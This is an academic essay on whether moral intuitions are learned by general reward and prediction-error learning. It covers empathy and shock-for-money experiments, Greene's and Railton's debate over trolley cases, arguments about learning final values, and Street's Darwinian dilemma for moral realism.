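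Railton cites evidence that children don't rely on approval alone. From about the age of six, some children in families that eat meat refuse to eat it. They give animal suffering as their reason more often than children from vegetarian families do. Nobody at home taught them this by praise, and they have seen people like them eat meat all their lives. They may have picked up the idea at school or from a book, so these cases don't show that a child can reach it unaided. But many other children hear the same idea and go on eating meat. Concern for the animals might explain why these few act on it, which approval at home can't.

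### Feeling what others feel

A learner who shares other people's pain gets a signal from the victim rather than from an audience. She may respond with distress of her own or with concern for the sufferer, and what she learns depends on which. Suppose her brother's crying counts as −6, comforting him stops the crying but itself counts as −2, and the act of leaving the room counts as 0. If r is her own distress, comforting him totals −2 and leaving totals 0 because she can no longer hear him, so she will learn to leave. If r reflects how he is doing, leaving totals −6 because he is still crying, so she will learn to comfort him.

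Adults seem to have both responses. Railton reports that a reaction resembling distress appears within 60 to 400 milliseconds of seeing someone in pain, and that responses associated with taking the other person's perspective follow at about 330 to 420 milliseconds. He suggests that the early reaction is an alarm that turns attention to the sufferer, much as fear turns attention to a threat. People differ in which response is stronger, and those more prone to distress are more likely to withdraw when helping requires a sacrifice. Railton points out that someone who imagines a trolley case could escape the distress by walking away, yet most people are willing to intervene in at least some such cases, including versions in which their choices affect real help for needy children. He thinks this is hard to explain unless people give some weight to what happens to strangers for its own sake.

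Even genuine concern responds to some morally important features more than others. *Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others* describes an experiment in which participants watched needles pierce another person's hand while a scanner recorded their brain activity. More than a month later, they judged dilemmas in which causing harm sometimes led to the best outcome and sometimes didn't. A stronger response to the needles, in a region towards the front of the brain, predicted a greater tendency to reject causing harm but didn't predict a tendency to choose the best outcome.

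A nurse who vaccinates children would misjudge the value of her work if she learned it from empathy alone, because she sees the children cry but doesn't see the illnesses that the injections prevent. She has to infer that benefit from her model of the world before she can feel anything about it.

People also feel more empathy for some people than for others. *Influence of Self-Relevance and Reputational Concerns on Altruistic Moral Decision Making* notes that people sacrifice more for family and friends. If the girl feels a quarter of her brother's misery and a fortieth of a stranger's, she will learn from the rule that robbing the stranger is a tenth as bad as robbing her brother. Prediction errors won't correct this, because her expectations about her own feelings will be correct.

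### The price of a shock

Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014), in *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, measured how much weight people give to strangers when real pain and money are at stake. In two experiments, 80 "deciders" chose between options that paired different amounts of money with different numbers of painful electric shocks. The decider always received the money, but the shocks went to the decider in some trials and to an anonymous stranger in others. Deciders knew their choices would stay secret.

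According to the University of Oxford's *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others*, participants gave up an average of 20p per shock to spare themselves and 40p to spare a stranger. They wanted more money for adding shocks than they would pay to prevent them. According to Medical Xpress (2014), they wanted an average of 30p for each extra shock to themselves and 50p for each one to the stranger.

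To analyse such choices, the researchers fitted models that put pain and money on one scale. *Modeling Morality in 3-D* reports that the best of them had separate measures of harm aversion for oneself and for others. In a simplified version, the value of accepting a more painful option is

extra money − (price per shock × extra shocks).

Suppose the offer is £6 for 15 extra shocks. The average decider would take the shocks herself, because at 30p each they cost £4.50 and the option is worth £1.50. She would refuse to give them to the stranger, because at 50p each they cost £7.50 and the option is worth −£1.50.

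The secrecy makes it unlikely that the deciders were just seeking approval, and a purely selfish person would have charged nothing for the stranger's pain. But the result doesn't show that people care about strangers twice as much as about themselves. When the deciders could give some of their winnings to charity at the end of the study, they gave only 20 percent on average. *The Psychologist*, the British Psychological Society's magazine, contrasts the result with people's selfishness in economic games, and suggests that direct physical suffering provokes a kind of empathy that another person's lack of money does not. *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making* reports that people also took longer to decide when the shocks would go to someone else. They know how much a shock hurts them but can only guess how much it hurts a stranger, so caution might account for part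 of the higher price they charged for the stranger's pain.

Volz, Welborn and Gobel (2017), in *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, again found that people gave up more money to spare a stranger from shocks than to spare themselves. But participants were very reluctant to take shocks so that a stranger could earn money. The researchers call this pattern "egoistically biased altruism". People seem to object mainly to hurting someone else for their own gain, which is one moral consideration among many and is different from valuing everyone's welfare equally.

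These prices don't show whether the choices were morally right. Some people think it is wrong to shock an unwilling stranger for any sum, and to them a decider who charges 50p is taking money for harm she has no right to inflict. The experiments also measure weights that adults already had when they arrived, so they can't show whether anyone learned those weights.

### Learning on someone else's behalf

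Other experiments let researchers watch people learn. In 2016 Patricia Lockwood and colleagues asked people to choose between pictures that brought rewards with different probabilities. The rewards went to the participant in some blocks, to another person in others, and to nobody in the rest. Participants learned to benefit the other person, but more slowly than they learned to benefit themselves. The more empathic participants learned to benefit the other person faster.

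People who learn more slowly about another person's reward don't necessarily value it less. If an action always brings a reward of 10, a learner with a learning rate of 0.2 will expect 8.9 after ten tries, and one with a rate of 0.1 will expect 6.5, but with enough practice both will end up close to 10. A lasting bias would have to come from r itself, as it does in the girl who feels a fortieth of a stranger's misery, and more practice would not correct it.

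In Lockwood's later experiment on avoiding shocks, people relied more on model-free learning for a stranger than for themselves. Neuroscience News' *Automatic Decision-Making Prevents Us Harming Others* reports that activity in the thalamus and caudate, two structures deep in the brain, tracked model-free prediction errors more for the stranger than for the participant. So people seem to apply the same kind of learning to others' outcomes as to their own, though with a different balance between model-free and model-based learning.

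In both of Lockwood's experiments, participants already knew which outcomes were good and bad for the other person. Maximilian Maier, Vanessa Cheung and Falk Lieder came closer to studying moral learning. In four experiments, more than 2,000 participants faced realistic dilemmas in which following a moral rule led to one choice and weighing costs and benefits led to the other. After each choice, they saw what happened. In later dilemmas, they relied more on whichever approach had turned out well. The dilemmas differed, so many participants must have learned something about how to decide and not just about particular acts. The change carried over to decisions about donating real money.

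This is good evidence that the outcomes of moral choices change how people make later ones. But the experimenters wrote the outcomes, and participants could learn from them only because they already regarded some as better than others. A strict Kantian would also object that an unlucky consequence doesn't show that keeping a promise is wrong. The experiment can't settle whether she is right, but if she is, participants who abandoned a rule after a bad outcome learned something useful about consequences while forming a false belief about right and wrong.

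### Guilt and standards of one's own

People also judge themselves by standards they already hold. Guilt, unlike approval, doesn't depend on anyone else knowing what a person did, and it can protect strangers for whom the person feels nothing. People apply such standards to others too. Railton mentions experiments in which people paid real money to punish someone who had treated a third party unfairly, although they had lost nothing themselves.

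When Crockett's group later scanned the brains of 28 people as they traded shocks for money, the results suggested that a standard of this kind was at work. In people who put a higher price on harming others, the dorsal striatum, a region sensitive to profit, responded less to money they could earn by hurting someone else. A region that tracked how much pain the other person would receive showed no such link with people's choices, though with so few participants this could be due to chance. Part of the prefrontal cortex tracked how blameworthy a harmful choice was. The pattern fits the idea that these people found money earned by harming others less attractive, rather than that their brains responded more strongly to the stranger's pain.

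An internal standard can be wrong, and guilt then reinforces the mistake. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery and feels terrible about it, because he believes he is helping to rob Jim's owner. He writes a letter telling her where Jim is. Then he remembers how kind Jim has been to him, tears the letter up, and concludes that he is wicked. His affection was a better guide than his guilt, which pushed him to betray a friend. But affection is a poor guide for a judge whose son is on trial. A learner whose signals conflict therefore seems to need a further standard for deciding which to trust.

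### Learning what to value for its own sake

In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) examines an argument that nothing could learn its most basic values. AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself, learned to value its queen more than its knights, in the thin sense that it protects the queen more carefully. But it will sacrifice the queen to win the game. The queen has instrumental value for it, while winning has final value, meaning that nothing further explains why it aims to win.

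According to the argument, AlphaZero could not learn a different final value. A hardware fault might give it one, but a random change isn't learning. Learning is a response to feedback, which compares how things are with how they should be and so requires a standard. If AlphaZero revised its aim of winning in order to do better by some standard, then that standard was its final value all along, and winning was only a means to meeting it.

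The argument has roots in Aristotle and Hume. The philosopher Nick Bostrom applies it to reward learning. The learner gets better at estimating which actions lead to reward, but its reward function, the rule that fixes how much reward each outcome brings, stays the same. In the toy example, the girl learns what taking toys is worth to her but not how much her brother's misery ought to count.

Chandra Sripada makes the same point in a talk, *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*. Sripada describes an agent that gets a reward of 10 for cheese and nothing for grapes. It might choose grapes by accident or because it doesn't know where the cheese is, but if it knows and makes no mistakes, it will always choose cheese. We could add a second reward function that selects the first, but the agent's learning couldn't change the second.

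Sripada challenges Railton's reply that moral starting assumptions are priors, which a rational learner revises. In Bayesian learning, enough evidence will often bring two people to agree even if they start by giving a hypothesis different probabilities, as long as neither probability is 0 or 1. Sripada argues that a reward function corresponds instead to the measure of accuracy that makes one set of beliefs count as better than another, which evidence about the world never revises. If he is right, experience will make a child who cares only about her own pain better at avoiding it, but won't teach her to care about anyone else's.

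Sripada offers an explanation of how people come to care about new things for their own sake. A boy enjoys being with his father and friends and likes watching athletes. He watches the Detroit Lions with them, grows attached to the team, and from then on finds a Lions victory rewarding in itself. A child who enjoys her brother's company might likewise grow attached to him and be glad when things go well for him, even if she gains nothing. On Sripada's account, the original sources of attachment are still unlearned, but they are things like company and affection, which nobody would call a moral faculty. The process is also indiscriminate, since a boy can become attached to a gang in the same way.

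Petersen's own reply is that people can learn a final value if it starts out vague enough. In an example he takes from Bostrom, a machine's aim is to realise whatever values someone has written down and sealed in an envelope. Its aim never changes, but it can learn a great deal about what the aim requires. Petersen thinks people are often in this position. In Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, Ebenezer Scrooge starts out hoarding money and ends up spreading good cheer. We could say that he acquired a new final value, or that he always wanted to be happy and discovered what happiness involves. Either way, he learned something about what to live for.

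Petersen relies on coherence, the degree to which a person's beliefs and aims support each other, to choose between ways of making a vague aim more precise. He illustrates the difficulty with Howard Raiffa, an expert on decision theory who had to choose between posts at Columbia and Harvard. Petersen imagines that Raiffa scored Harvard 7 for research, 8 for comfort and 4 for culture, and Columbia 5, 6 and 9. If research, comfort and culture have weights of 5, 3 and 2, Harvard wins by 67 to 61. If the weights are 3, 3 and 4, Columbia wins by 69 to 61. People agonise over such choices because they think some weights really are better for them than others. Petersen takes this as a sign that they are after something further, such as happiness, which they understand only dimly.

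Moral learning might work like this too. Huck could notice that his guilt conflicts with his gratitude to Jim, with his own hatred of being locked up, and with what he has seen of Jim's love for his children. The belief that Jim is property fits badly with all of these, so he has reason to give it up, even though no single observation refutes it. This account describes moral progress better than a fixed reward function does, but it depends heavily on what the learner starts with. Huck already cares about Jim, while a thoroughly selfish person could make his aims cohere by becoming more consistently selfish. Petersen recognizes that the starting mixture of aims must be right and calls finding it "the recipe problem". A defender of the learning view can say that evolution supplied the mixture in people, but must then admit that some concern for others comes before moral learning and makes it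 possible.

The argument about final values concerns what learners pursue, but people may be able to know a moral truth without pursuing anything because of it. Hume's sensible knave, as Railton describes him, can know that breaking his word is unjust and not care. So a learner with a fixed reward function might still learn what is wrong without changing her final values, as she might learn the rules of a religion she doesn't practise. But something would still have to correct her beliefs about wrongness, and for her, r is only evidence of what she likes.

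### Moral value in the brain

If people weigh moral considerations with the same abilities they use for rewards, moral decisions and decisions about rewards should depend on some of the same brain regions. In 2010 Amitai Shenhav and Joshua Greene scanned people who judged whether it would be acceptable to sacrifice one life to save a larger group. They varied the size of the group and the probability that its members would die without help. If ten people each have a 50 percent chance of dying, for example, rescuing them saves an expected five lives. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the ventral striatum tracked this expected number. Both regions also respond to the expected value of ordinary rewards such as money.

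Later reviews reach similar conclusions. Greene and Young (2020) write that many neural systems shape moral thinking and that none so far appears to be specifically moral. They give the central role to systems that represent the value of actions and outcomes, which receive information from systems that represent other people's mental states. Analyses that combine many scanning studies have linked ethical judgment to the default network, a set of connected brain regions that also support memory, imagining the future, thinking about what might have been, and working out what other people think. Railton recalls that some researchers had first looked for a region specialised for ethical judgment. His account predicts the link to the default network, though he warns that it is much too early for a definite picture.

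However, overlapping activity is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. A scanner divides the brain into small blocks and measures changes in blood oxygen in each. Every block contains a vast number of neurons, so one group could respond to money and a neighbouring group to lives, and the image would show a single active spot. Two tasks may also activate the same region for a reason unrelated to value, for example because both require concentration.

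Nativists can accept that the brain processes moral value and reward value in overlapping regions. Mikhail's moral grammar classifies an act before anyone decides what to do about it. An innate mechanism could classify pushing the man in the Footbridge case as battery, then pass the result to the same system that weighs money and food. People would then have an inborn moral faculty even though the brain had no separate region for moral value.

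Activity in separate brain regions also doesn't prove that moral value and reward value are learned differently. In Lockwood's 2016 experiment, a region called the subgenual anterior cingulate cortex tracked prediction errors when people earned rewards for someone else but not when they earned them for themselves, yet the signal followed the same rule in both cases. Other researchers have found that activity tracked the value of human lives in one region and of money in another, and have concluded that the brain represents the two kinds of value separately. This is evidence against a single store of value, but the brain could still learn both kinds in the same way.

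*Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* reports that citalopram, an antidepressant that acts on serotonin, made people less willing to accept money for shocks. The effect was about the same whether the shocks were for themselves or someone else. In the placebo groups, people paid about 10p more per shock to spare others than to spare themselves, which confirms the earlier gap. The drug's similar effect on both choices isn't proof of a shared system, since a drug can affect two separate systems at once. But it is better evidence than overlapping activity on brain scans, because the experiment changed brain chemistry and measured the result.

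### Psychopathy and brain damage

People with impaired reward learning provide another test. Railton draws on work by the psychologist James Blair, who found that people with psychopathic traits have trouble using unpleasant experiences to guide what they do next. They therefore fail to foresee harms, and hurt themselves as well as others. Railton suggests that psychopathy might be a learning disorder, contrary to the popular picture of the psychopath as a brilliantly rational person who lacks only a conscience. Railton adds that psychopaths have serious deficits in attention and impulse control, and find it hard to keep to long-term plans.

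If moral knowledge came from a faculty of its own, we might expect to find people who had lost that faculty and nothing else. Psychopaths don't fit that description. But Railton also discusses people with "Machiavellian" personalities, who can be quite intelligent and prosper for a long time by exploiting others. They evidently learn very well from what happens to them, yet they seem to lack concern for the people they exploit, and good reward learning hasn't produced it. Psychopathy may likewise combine poor learning with little concern for others, and the first needn't cause the second.

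According to Railton, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the neighbouring frontopolar cortex help people simulate how things would feel for others or for their own future selves. Early damage to the ventromedial region can seriously impair moral learning. Dementia that affects the frontopolar region can sharply reduce both moral sensitivity and ordinary prudence, even though the patients' beliefs about what is right don't change. This joint decline supports Hume's idea that people use the same ability to care about others and about their own future. The unchanged beliefs suggest that, at least in adults, knowing what is wrong depends less on this system than being moved by that knowledge does. Intuitionists could find some support in this, but so could learning theorists, who can say that these patients learned their beliefs while they were well.

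### Does the brain use a common currency?

The deciders in the shock experiments weighed money for themselves against pain for a stranger. An obvious explanation is that the brain converts both into a single measure of value, a "common currency", and picks the option with the higher total. Sripada defends this view in *The Valuationist Model of Human Agent Architecture* (2025) and *The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making and Intersystem Competition* (2026). In his talk, he describes reward learning as a model that covers monetary, social and moral choices, bodily movements, and attention. If moral considerations compete with hunger and tiredness for control of what someone does, then plausibly something puts them on the same scale.

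Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv dispute this in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)* (2021). They accept that the activity of many neurons rises and falls with estimated value. But researchers estimate value from people's choices, so anything in the brain that helps to produce a choice will tend to vary with it. Hayden and Niv think that brains may often learn directly what to do in a situation, without computing what each option is worth. A person who learns this way becomes more likely to repeat actions that turned out well and less likely to repeat those that turned out badly. After enough practice, she may make the same choices as she would by comparing the options' values.

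People can also decide by simple rules that involve no exchange rate. One person might reject every option that hurts the stranger more, then take whichever remaining option pays best. No sum would persuade her, so she has no price per shock. Another might charge 40p per shock in one setting and £2 in the next, depending on the last few offers. The averages from the shock experiments look like prices, but they could include people of both kinds. A supporter of common currency can answer that many people take the money once there is enough of it, and that a model with a stable price for each person predicts their choices well. This shows that the currency is a useful description of people's choices, which Hayden and Niv could accept.

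Hayden and Niv's argument challenges Railton's idea of an "evaluative landscape", which represents how good or bad the possibilities are. If Hayden and Niv are right, people may rely less on such a representation and more on a repertoire of learned responses. General learning could still explain how people acquired those responses, since learning what to do also requires feedback about how things turned out. But we would still need to explain where that feedback gets its moral content.

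Suppose, though, that Sripada is right and each person's brain does measure all values on a single scale. The average decider counts a shock to a stranger as a loss of 40p and a shock to herself as a loss of 20p. A torturer might count a shock to a stranger as no loss, or even as a gain. Both add, subtract and learn from their errors in the same way, so checking their calculations would not show which of them values the shocks wrongly.

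## Do learned moral intuitions track moral truth?

The torturer who counts a stranger's pain as a gain may have learned that value as efficiently as the average decider learned hers. So even if people learn their moral intuitions, those intuitions may not be knowledge, which has to be true and not just by luck. Suppose a child's parents teach her that theft is wrong only because a fortune-teller told them to. Her belief is true by luck, because she would have learned to approve of theft if the fortune-teller had recommended it. Roughly, an intuition tracks moral truth if the process that produced it tends to produce true ones.

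### Aversion to the act itself

In 2013 Cushman and Crockett independently proposed that much of people's opposition to harmful acts comes from model-free learning, which attaches values to the acts themselves. Shoving people has usually led to tears, retaliation or punishment, so the thought of a shove comes to feel bad in itself. A model-based system predicts what a particular shove would achieve. Ayars (2016) describes the conflict in Footbridge as one between the value of an outcome, saving five lives, and the disvalue of an action, pushing the man. Both sides of this conflict involve feeling, including the wish to save the five, whereas psychologists had often described such conflicts as emotion against reason.

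Suppose each death counts as −10. On outcomes alone, pushing the man scores −10 and standing by scores −50, so pushing is better by 40. The stored aversion to pushing reverses this verdict only if it subtracts more than 40. If it subtracts 60, pushing scores −70 and the bystander refuses. Few people have any stored aversion to moving a switch, so in Switch the scores stay at −10 and −50, and the bystander acts. With twenty workers on the track, standing by would score −200, and the same bystander would push.

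*Simulating Murder*, by Cushman, Gray and colleagues, supports the idea of a stored aversion to violent acts. They reasoned that someone who dislikes violence only for its results should not mind stabbing an experimenter with a rubber knife, whereas someone with an aversion to the act itself should. People's blood vessels constricted more when they carried out fake attacks than when they watched them, and people whose vessels constricted more were less willing to endorse harm in a moral dilemma. But perhaps holding the knife made participants imagine a real stabbing more vividly than watching did, in which case they were still reacting to an outcome.

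Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014), in *Bad Actions or Bad Outcomes?*, used questionnaires to measure how much people dislike seeing others suffer and how much they dislike performing the acts that typically cause suffering. Only dislike of the acts consistently predicted how people judged moral dilemmas. Concern for victims may still play a part. In the footbridge dilemma, someone who hates suffering has a reason to spare the man on the bridge and a reason to save the five people his death would save, and the two could cancel out.

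Ayars raises further problems for the model-free account. People learn to avoid many things that they don't think are wrong, such as touching a hot stove, so a moral verdict must involve more than a stored aversion. Little evidence supports one of the account's central predictions, that people with different histories of reward and punishment will make different moral judgments. The account also needs extra assumptions to explain why intentions matter, since a deliberate shove and an accidental one can involve the same movement.

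### Greene's three rats

In *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, Greene (2017) accepts the model-free account and argues that it gives people reason to distrust some of their firmest intuitions. He once suspected that people are born with a special reaction to violence at close quarters. He now thinks general learning mostly explains the reaction, but he doesn't think this makes it more trustworthy.

According to Greene, learning produces good intuitions only from good data and good training. Good data are representative of the cases the learner will face later. A person who learns to fish in the Caribbean will probably manage in the Mediterranean, but not on a frozen lake in Manitoba. Good training gives feedback that matches what the learner ultimately values. Greene imagines a rat whose favourite food contains a slow poison that it can't taste. Every meal is rewarding, so the rat learns to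 eat the food that will kill it. A rat that used model-based learning would make the same mistake unless its model included the poison.

Our intuition about the footbridge case comes from experience that doesn't fit the case. In ordinary life, people who push others off high places cause terrible harm and save nobody, so we learn to recoil from doing it. The example, however, stipulates that pushing will have the best results. Greene compares us to a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. He imagines three rat philosophers. The first, representing Kant, presses out of duty. The second, representing Aristotle, thinks that only a rat of poor character could sit unmoved beside such a lever. The third, representing the utilitarian John Stuart Mill, notices that pressing does no good and stops, though she still feels uneasy. Greene sides with the third.

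The comparison assumes much of what Greene's opponents deny. We know that the only point of pressing the lever was to get food, but Kantians and utilitarians disagree about whether the only point of not pushing people is to prevent bad results. A Kantian thinks the man has a claim not to be used as a trolley brake, and the stipulation about results doesn't remove that claim. Greene can reply that past results fully explain why people find pushing so repellent, so we needn't suppose they have detected any such claim. This is a reason to give the feeling less weight, but it doesn't show that the man has no such claim.

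The utilitarian verdict also rests on what looks like an intuition that it is better for more people to be happy. Greene answers that this is a judgment about a goal and isn't tied to any type of act, so it doesn't go wrong when an act has unusual results. But people could still have the wrong goal, as the rat with the poisoned food did.

Greene is more persuasive about slavery. The philosopher John Rawls objected that utilitarianism would approve of slavery if slavery maximised happiness. Greene asks whether anyone would agree to be a slave for half her life to own one for the other half. If nobody would, a world where slavery maximises happiness is so unlike ours that "slavery" there means something else. People who recoil from the example are probably reacting to slavery as they know it, so their reaction is weak evidence about slavery in the imagined world.

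### Railton's classroom polls

Greene and Railton agree that people learn their intuitions and that biased experience can distort them. But Railton thinks the intuition about Footbridge reflects real knowledge of people. He illustrates this with confidential polls of undergraduates in his ethics lectures at the University of Michigan, taken over several years. He stresses that these were informal polls, not controlled experiments, and calls them only suggestive.

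Railton added two cases to the usual trolley cases. In Beckon, a large man stands across the track and can't see the trolley. If you beckon to him, he will step onto the track and die, and his body will stop the trolley before it reaches the five workers. In Wave, you can wave the five off the track, but another man who sees you waving will step onto it and be killed. He also asked students whether they would trust a roommate more or less after learning that the roommate had acted in one of these ways. The table includes Loop, where the side track rejoins the main one and only a man's body will stop the trolley.

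| Case | Students who would act | Effect on trust in a roommate who acted |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | about 80% | mostly none |
| Loop | about 80% | mostly none |
| Wave | 70–90% | mostly none |
| Footbridge | about 25% | 70–80% would trust the roommate less |
| Beckon | 30–40% | much the same as Footbridge |

Most students think the action in Beckon is wrong, even though nobody pushes anyone and the victim is some way off, so an aversion to using force on someone can't explain their answer. A rule against using people as a means doesn't fit all the answers either, because the man in Loop is also used as a means. But the figure for Loop is less reliable than the others. Far fewer people approved in the internet survey by Hauser, Mikhail and colleagues, and answers to Loop may depend on which cases people judge first.

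The answers about trust fit Railton's view that people judge what kind of person would do such a thing. He thinks a general model of someone's character predicts her behaviour better than a list of her past acts. His students also imagined meeting the dead man's family. After Switch, Loop or Wave, they mostly expected regret and guilt, and some thought the family might understand. After Footbridge or Beckon, they expected regret and shame, and hardly any hoped to be understood. Railton infers from the shame that they thought the act would reveal a defect of character. He also cites studies in which people who approved of pushing scored higher on average for psychopathic traits and lower for altruism, though he notes that later work qualifies this finding.

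Greene could answer that his argument doesn't require force to be the only thing people have learned to dislike. Luring someone to his death nearly always has terrible results too, so Greene can explain Beckon in the same way as Footbridge. In another of Railton's cases, most students approve of pushing an innocent person into a terrorist to save a busload of people. Greene suggests that perhaps the push still feels bad, but the context makes the feeling easy to override. His point is that the feeling depends on past experience, whatever features it responds to.

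He could also say that judgments of character suffer from the same bad data. Most people who would throw a stranger off a bridge are dangerous, so it makes sense to avoid them. But someone who did it only because there was no other way to save five lives might be safe to live with. Even if she isn't, she could still have done the right thing despite her bad character.

Railton's figures suggest that his students saw this. Between 25 and 30 percent thought one should push the man, but only about 5 percent would trust a roommate more for having done it. So at least a fifth of the class approved of the act without trusting the person more for it. The polls can't show which judgment came first, since students may have distrusted the roommate because they already thought the act wrong.

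Students' answers to questions about self-driving cars give Railton some support, because these cars have no driver whose character could matter. A steady 70 to 80 percent of his students would program a car to swerve away from five pedestrians and kill one bystander. At first only 35 percent would let it swerve into a wall and kill its passenger, but over several years this rose to 65 percent. Their answers about people and trolleys hardly changed. Railton suggests that students gradually stopped thinking of the car as a person, but they may just have gotten used to the idea of such cars.

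### Rational learning and reliable intuitions

Even if Railton is right about how his students think, their intuitions could be wrong. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* therefore argues that philosophers should give reasons for trusting their intuitions, even if those intuitions come from rational learning.

This seems right, because a learner can reason perfectly from misleading evidence. If someone draws ten red marbles from a bag, she should expect the next one to be red, even if a trickster has arranged for her to draw only red ones. Her expectation is rational because of how she used the evidence, but whether it is reliable also depends on how she got that evidence. Railton says much the same when he compares intuition with perception, which justifies beliefs only until there is reason to doubt them.

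The demand for reasons could go too far, though. Nobody can show that their senses are reliable without using them, and someone who had to justify every intuition before relying on any could never start. The demand is more reasonable when, for instance, thoughtful people have opposite intuitions or a case is very unlike anything they have experienced. Both are true of the footbridge case, but neither is true of the intuition that it is wrong to humiliate a colleague for fun.

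The philosopher James Hutton argues that people can get moral knowledge from unreliable emotions if they learn to notice warning signs. A person may feel uneasy about her own anger, realise that she is in a bad mood, or see that her friends look puzzled. Suppose that 60 of her 100 emotional reactions fit the situation, and that warning signs accompany 6 of those 60 and 32 of the 40 that don't fit. If she ignores every reaction that comes with a warning, she is left with 54 that fit and 8 that don't, so about 87 percent of the beliefs she bases on them are right.

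Hutton claims this only for people who are already moderately virtuous. The restriction matters because in a town where everyone shares a prejudice, her friends won't look puzzled when she expresses it, and she may feel no unease. If these warnings were as likely after good reactions as after bad ones, paying attention to them would leave her at 60 percent.

### What corrects a moral error?

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman is known for studying errors of intuitive judgment, and Gary Klein for studying skilled intuition. Greene reports that when they compared their views in 2009, they agreed that whether to trust an expert's intuitions depends on how predictable her environment is and how much opportunity she has had to learn its regularities. Chess is predictable because the pieces always move in the same ways, and a master has had many chances to learn from games she lost through her own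 mistakes.

A moral learner may know people well and still get the wrong kind of feedback. Railton imagines a defence lawyer with a strong case who senses that she is losing the jury. She drops her usual detached manner, speaks from the heart, and wins. She has learned to read juries over years of trials, and her intuition deserves trust. But she has learned what persuades people, not what is just. In Greene's version, the prosecutor reads the jury even better. He plays on its racial fears, and it convicts an innocent man. His success would confirm his intuitions just as the lawyer's success confirmed hers.

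Ordinary life corrects many of the factual beliefs that moral judgments rely on. If a girl trusts a friend who tells secrets, she will find out that the friend can't keep them. But if she expects her brother to howl and thinks his howling doesn't matter, hearing it won't change her mind. Someone else has to object, and what she learns then depends on that person's values. Greene thinks learning from other people's objections works fairly well for rules against lying, stealing and hitting within a group, since everyone in it needs such rules. It works badly for disputes between groups, because each group rewards its members for agreeing with it. Greene thinks even beliefs about climate change can spread through such rewards.

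In the Future of Life Institute interview, Railton says that people correct their moral opinions through established practices of moral criticism. He judges these practices by whether they help to solve problems, for instance by finding arrangements from which everyone gains. He doesn't use average opinion as the standard, because most of us think it has improved over the last few centuries and could improve further. He admits that he hasn't proved from scratch that anyone has moral knowledge, but points out that nobody can do this for any kind of knowledge.

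This kind of criticism provides feedback when everyone affected can take part. If a rota leaves one flatmate with all the washing-up, she will complain, and the others can see that it isn't working. Criticism is less useful for deciding who an arrangement has to benefit. Two farmers can agree on a price for a calf that suits them both, but the calf can't object, and a critic will object on its behalf only if they already think its interests count.

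### Learning from a biased sample

Railton's example of prejudice against gay people shows how a good learner can go wrong. When being found out as gay could ruin a person's life, most gay people hid it. Suppose a town has 1,000 people, 50 of whom are gay, and scandals have exposed two of them. The heterosexual residents know of only two gay people, both in disgrace. They also know the other 48, but assume they are heterosexual. Anyone who generalises from the cases she can identify will associate being gay with disgrace in every case, although only 2 of the 50 gay residents, or 4 percent, are in disgrace.

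More experience of the same kind would only make her more confident. The prejudice also helps create its own evidence, because it gives the other 48 a reason to stay hidden. If 20 of them come out and turn out to be ordinary neighbours, the association drops to 2 in 22, or about 9 percent. Railton attributes much of the actual change in attitudes to discoveries of this kind.

Greene agrees, but thinks gay people had an unusual advantage. They are born into all kinds of families, including hostile ones, so prejudiced parents could discover that they already loved a gay person. A white couple with racist views, by contrast, won't unexpectedly have a Black child. People have fewer such chances to correct their prejudices against groups that live apart from them. Greene adds that if general learning can lead people to give up their prejudices, it must also have led many people to acquire them.

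Bad training also contributed, since people who joined in the contempt won approval and those who objected risked suspicion. A learner in that town could have considered how she got her evidence, as well as what it seemed to show, and noticed that the people she was judging had every reason to hide from her. Greene and Railton both recommend this kind of reflection and think the psychology of learning can help people do it. But she can use it to recognize that her sample was biased only if she has some idea of what an unbiased one would include.

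### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Better evidence doesn't replace the values a learner starts with. If other people's pain distresses a child before anyone has taught her to mind it, evolution is probably part of the reason. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that such influences create a problem for realism, the view that some evaluative truths hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including those we would have after reflection.

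Creatures that treated danger as a reason to jump off cliffs, or kinship as a reason to attack, left few descendants. Street thinks this helps explain why people nearly everywhere believe they owe more to their own children than to strangers and should repay those who help them. In her view, natural selection shaped these beliefs indirectly, through simpler inherited tendencies. A bird feels a pull to feed its chicks, and similar tendencies in our ancestors influenced the judgments people came to make. If we had evolved more like lions, men might feel they ought to kill other men's infants, and our considered moral views would probably differ too. Street acknowledges that the evolutionary details are speculative.

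She asks realists how this influence relates to moral truth. If they say there is no relation, then trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by great luck.

Alternatively, realists might say that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise evaluative truths. Derek Parfit suggested that humans evolved to respond to reasons, as cheetahs evolved to run fast. Street thinks there is a better explanation. Parents who feel that they must feed their children will have more surviving descendants whether or not they ought to feed them. The feeling links a situation to a useful response, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. This explanation is simpler because it doesn't refer to independent evaluative truths, whereas we can hardly explain why noticing cliffs helped our ancestors without referring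 to cliffs.

If Street is right, a child could learn flawlessly from her moral prediction errors and still be led away from any independent moral truth. In Greene's terms, evolution would be a bad trainer, because it favoured ancestors who left more descendants, whether or not their moral judgments were true.

A realist can reply that people can correct their intuitions by reflecting. They notice that they favour their relatives, ask whether this is fair, and sometimes change their minds. May (2019) gives reasoning a foundational role in moral thought and defends moral knowledge against several challenges from psychology. Street accepts that reflection has greatly changed people's values. But she points out that people can assess one value only by relying on others, and natural selection influenced those too, so on her view reflection is as unreliable as the intuitions it is meant to correct.

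Railton's naturalism gives realists a better reply, at least about what is good for a particular creature. If that consists in facts about the creature's needs, selection would have favoured judging it accurately. The reply is much weaker for moral rightness, which Railton takes to require giving everyone's interests equal weight, because we would expect selection to favour concern for relatives and allies. Street could also ask how we know that goodness consists in meeting needs, if not by consulting the values that evolution gave us.

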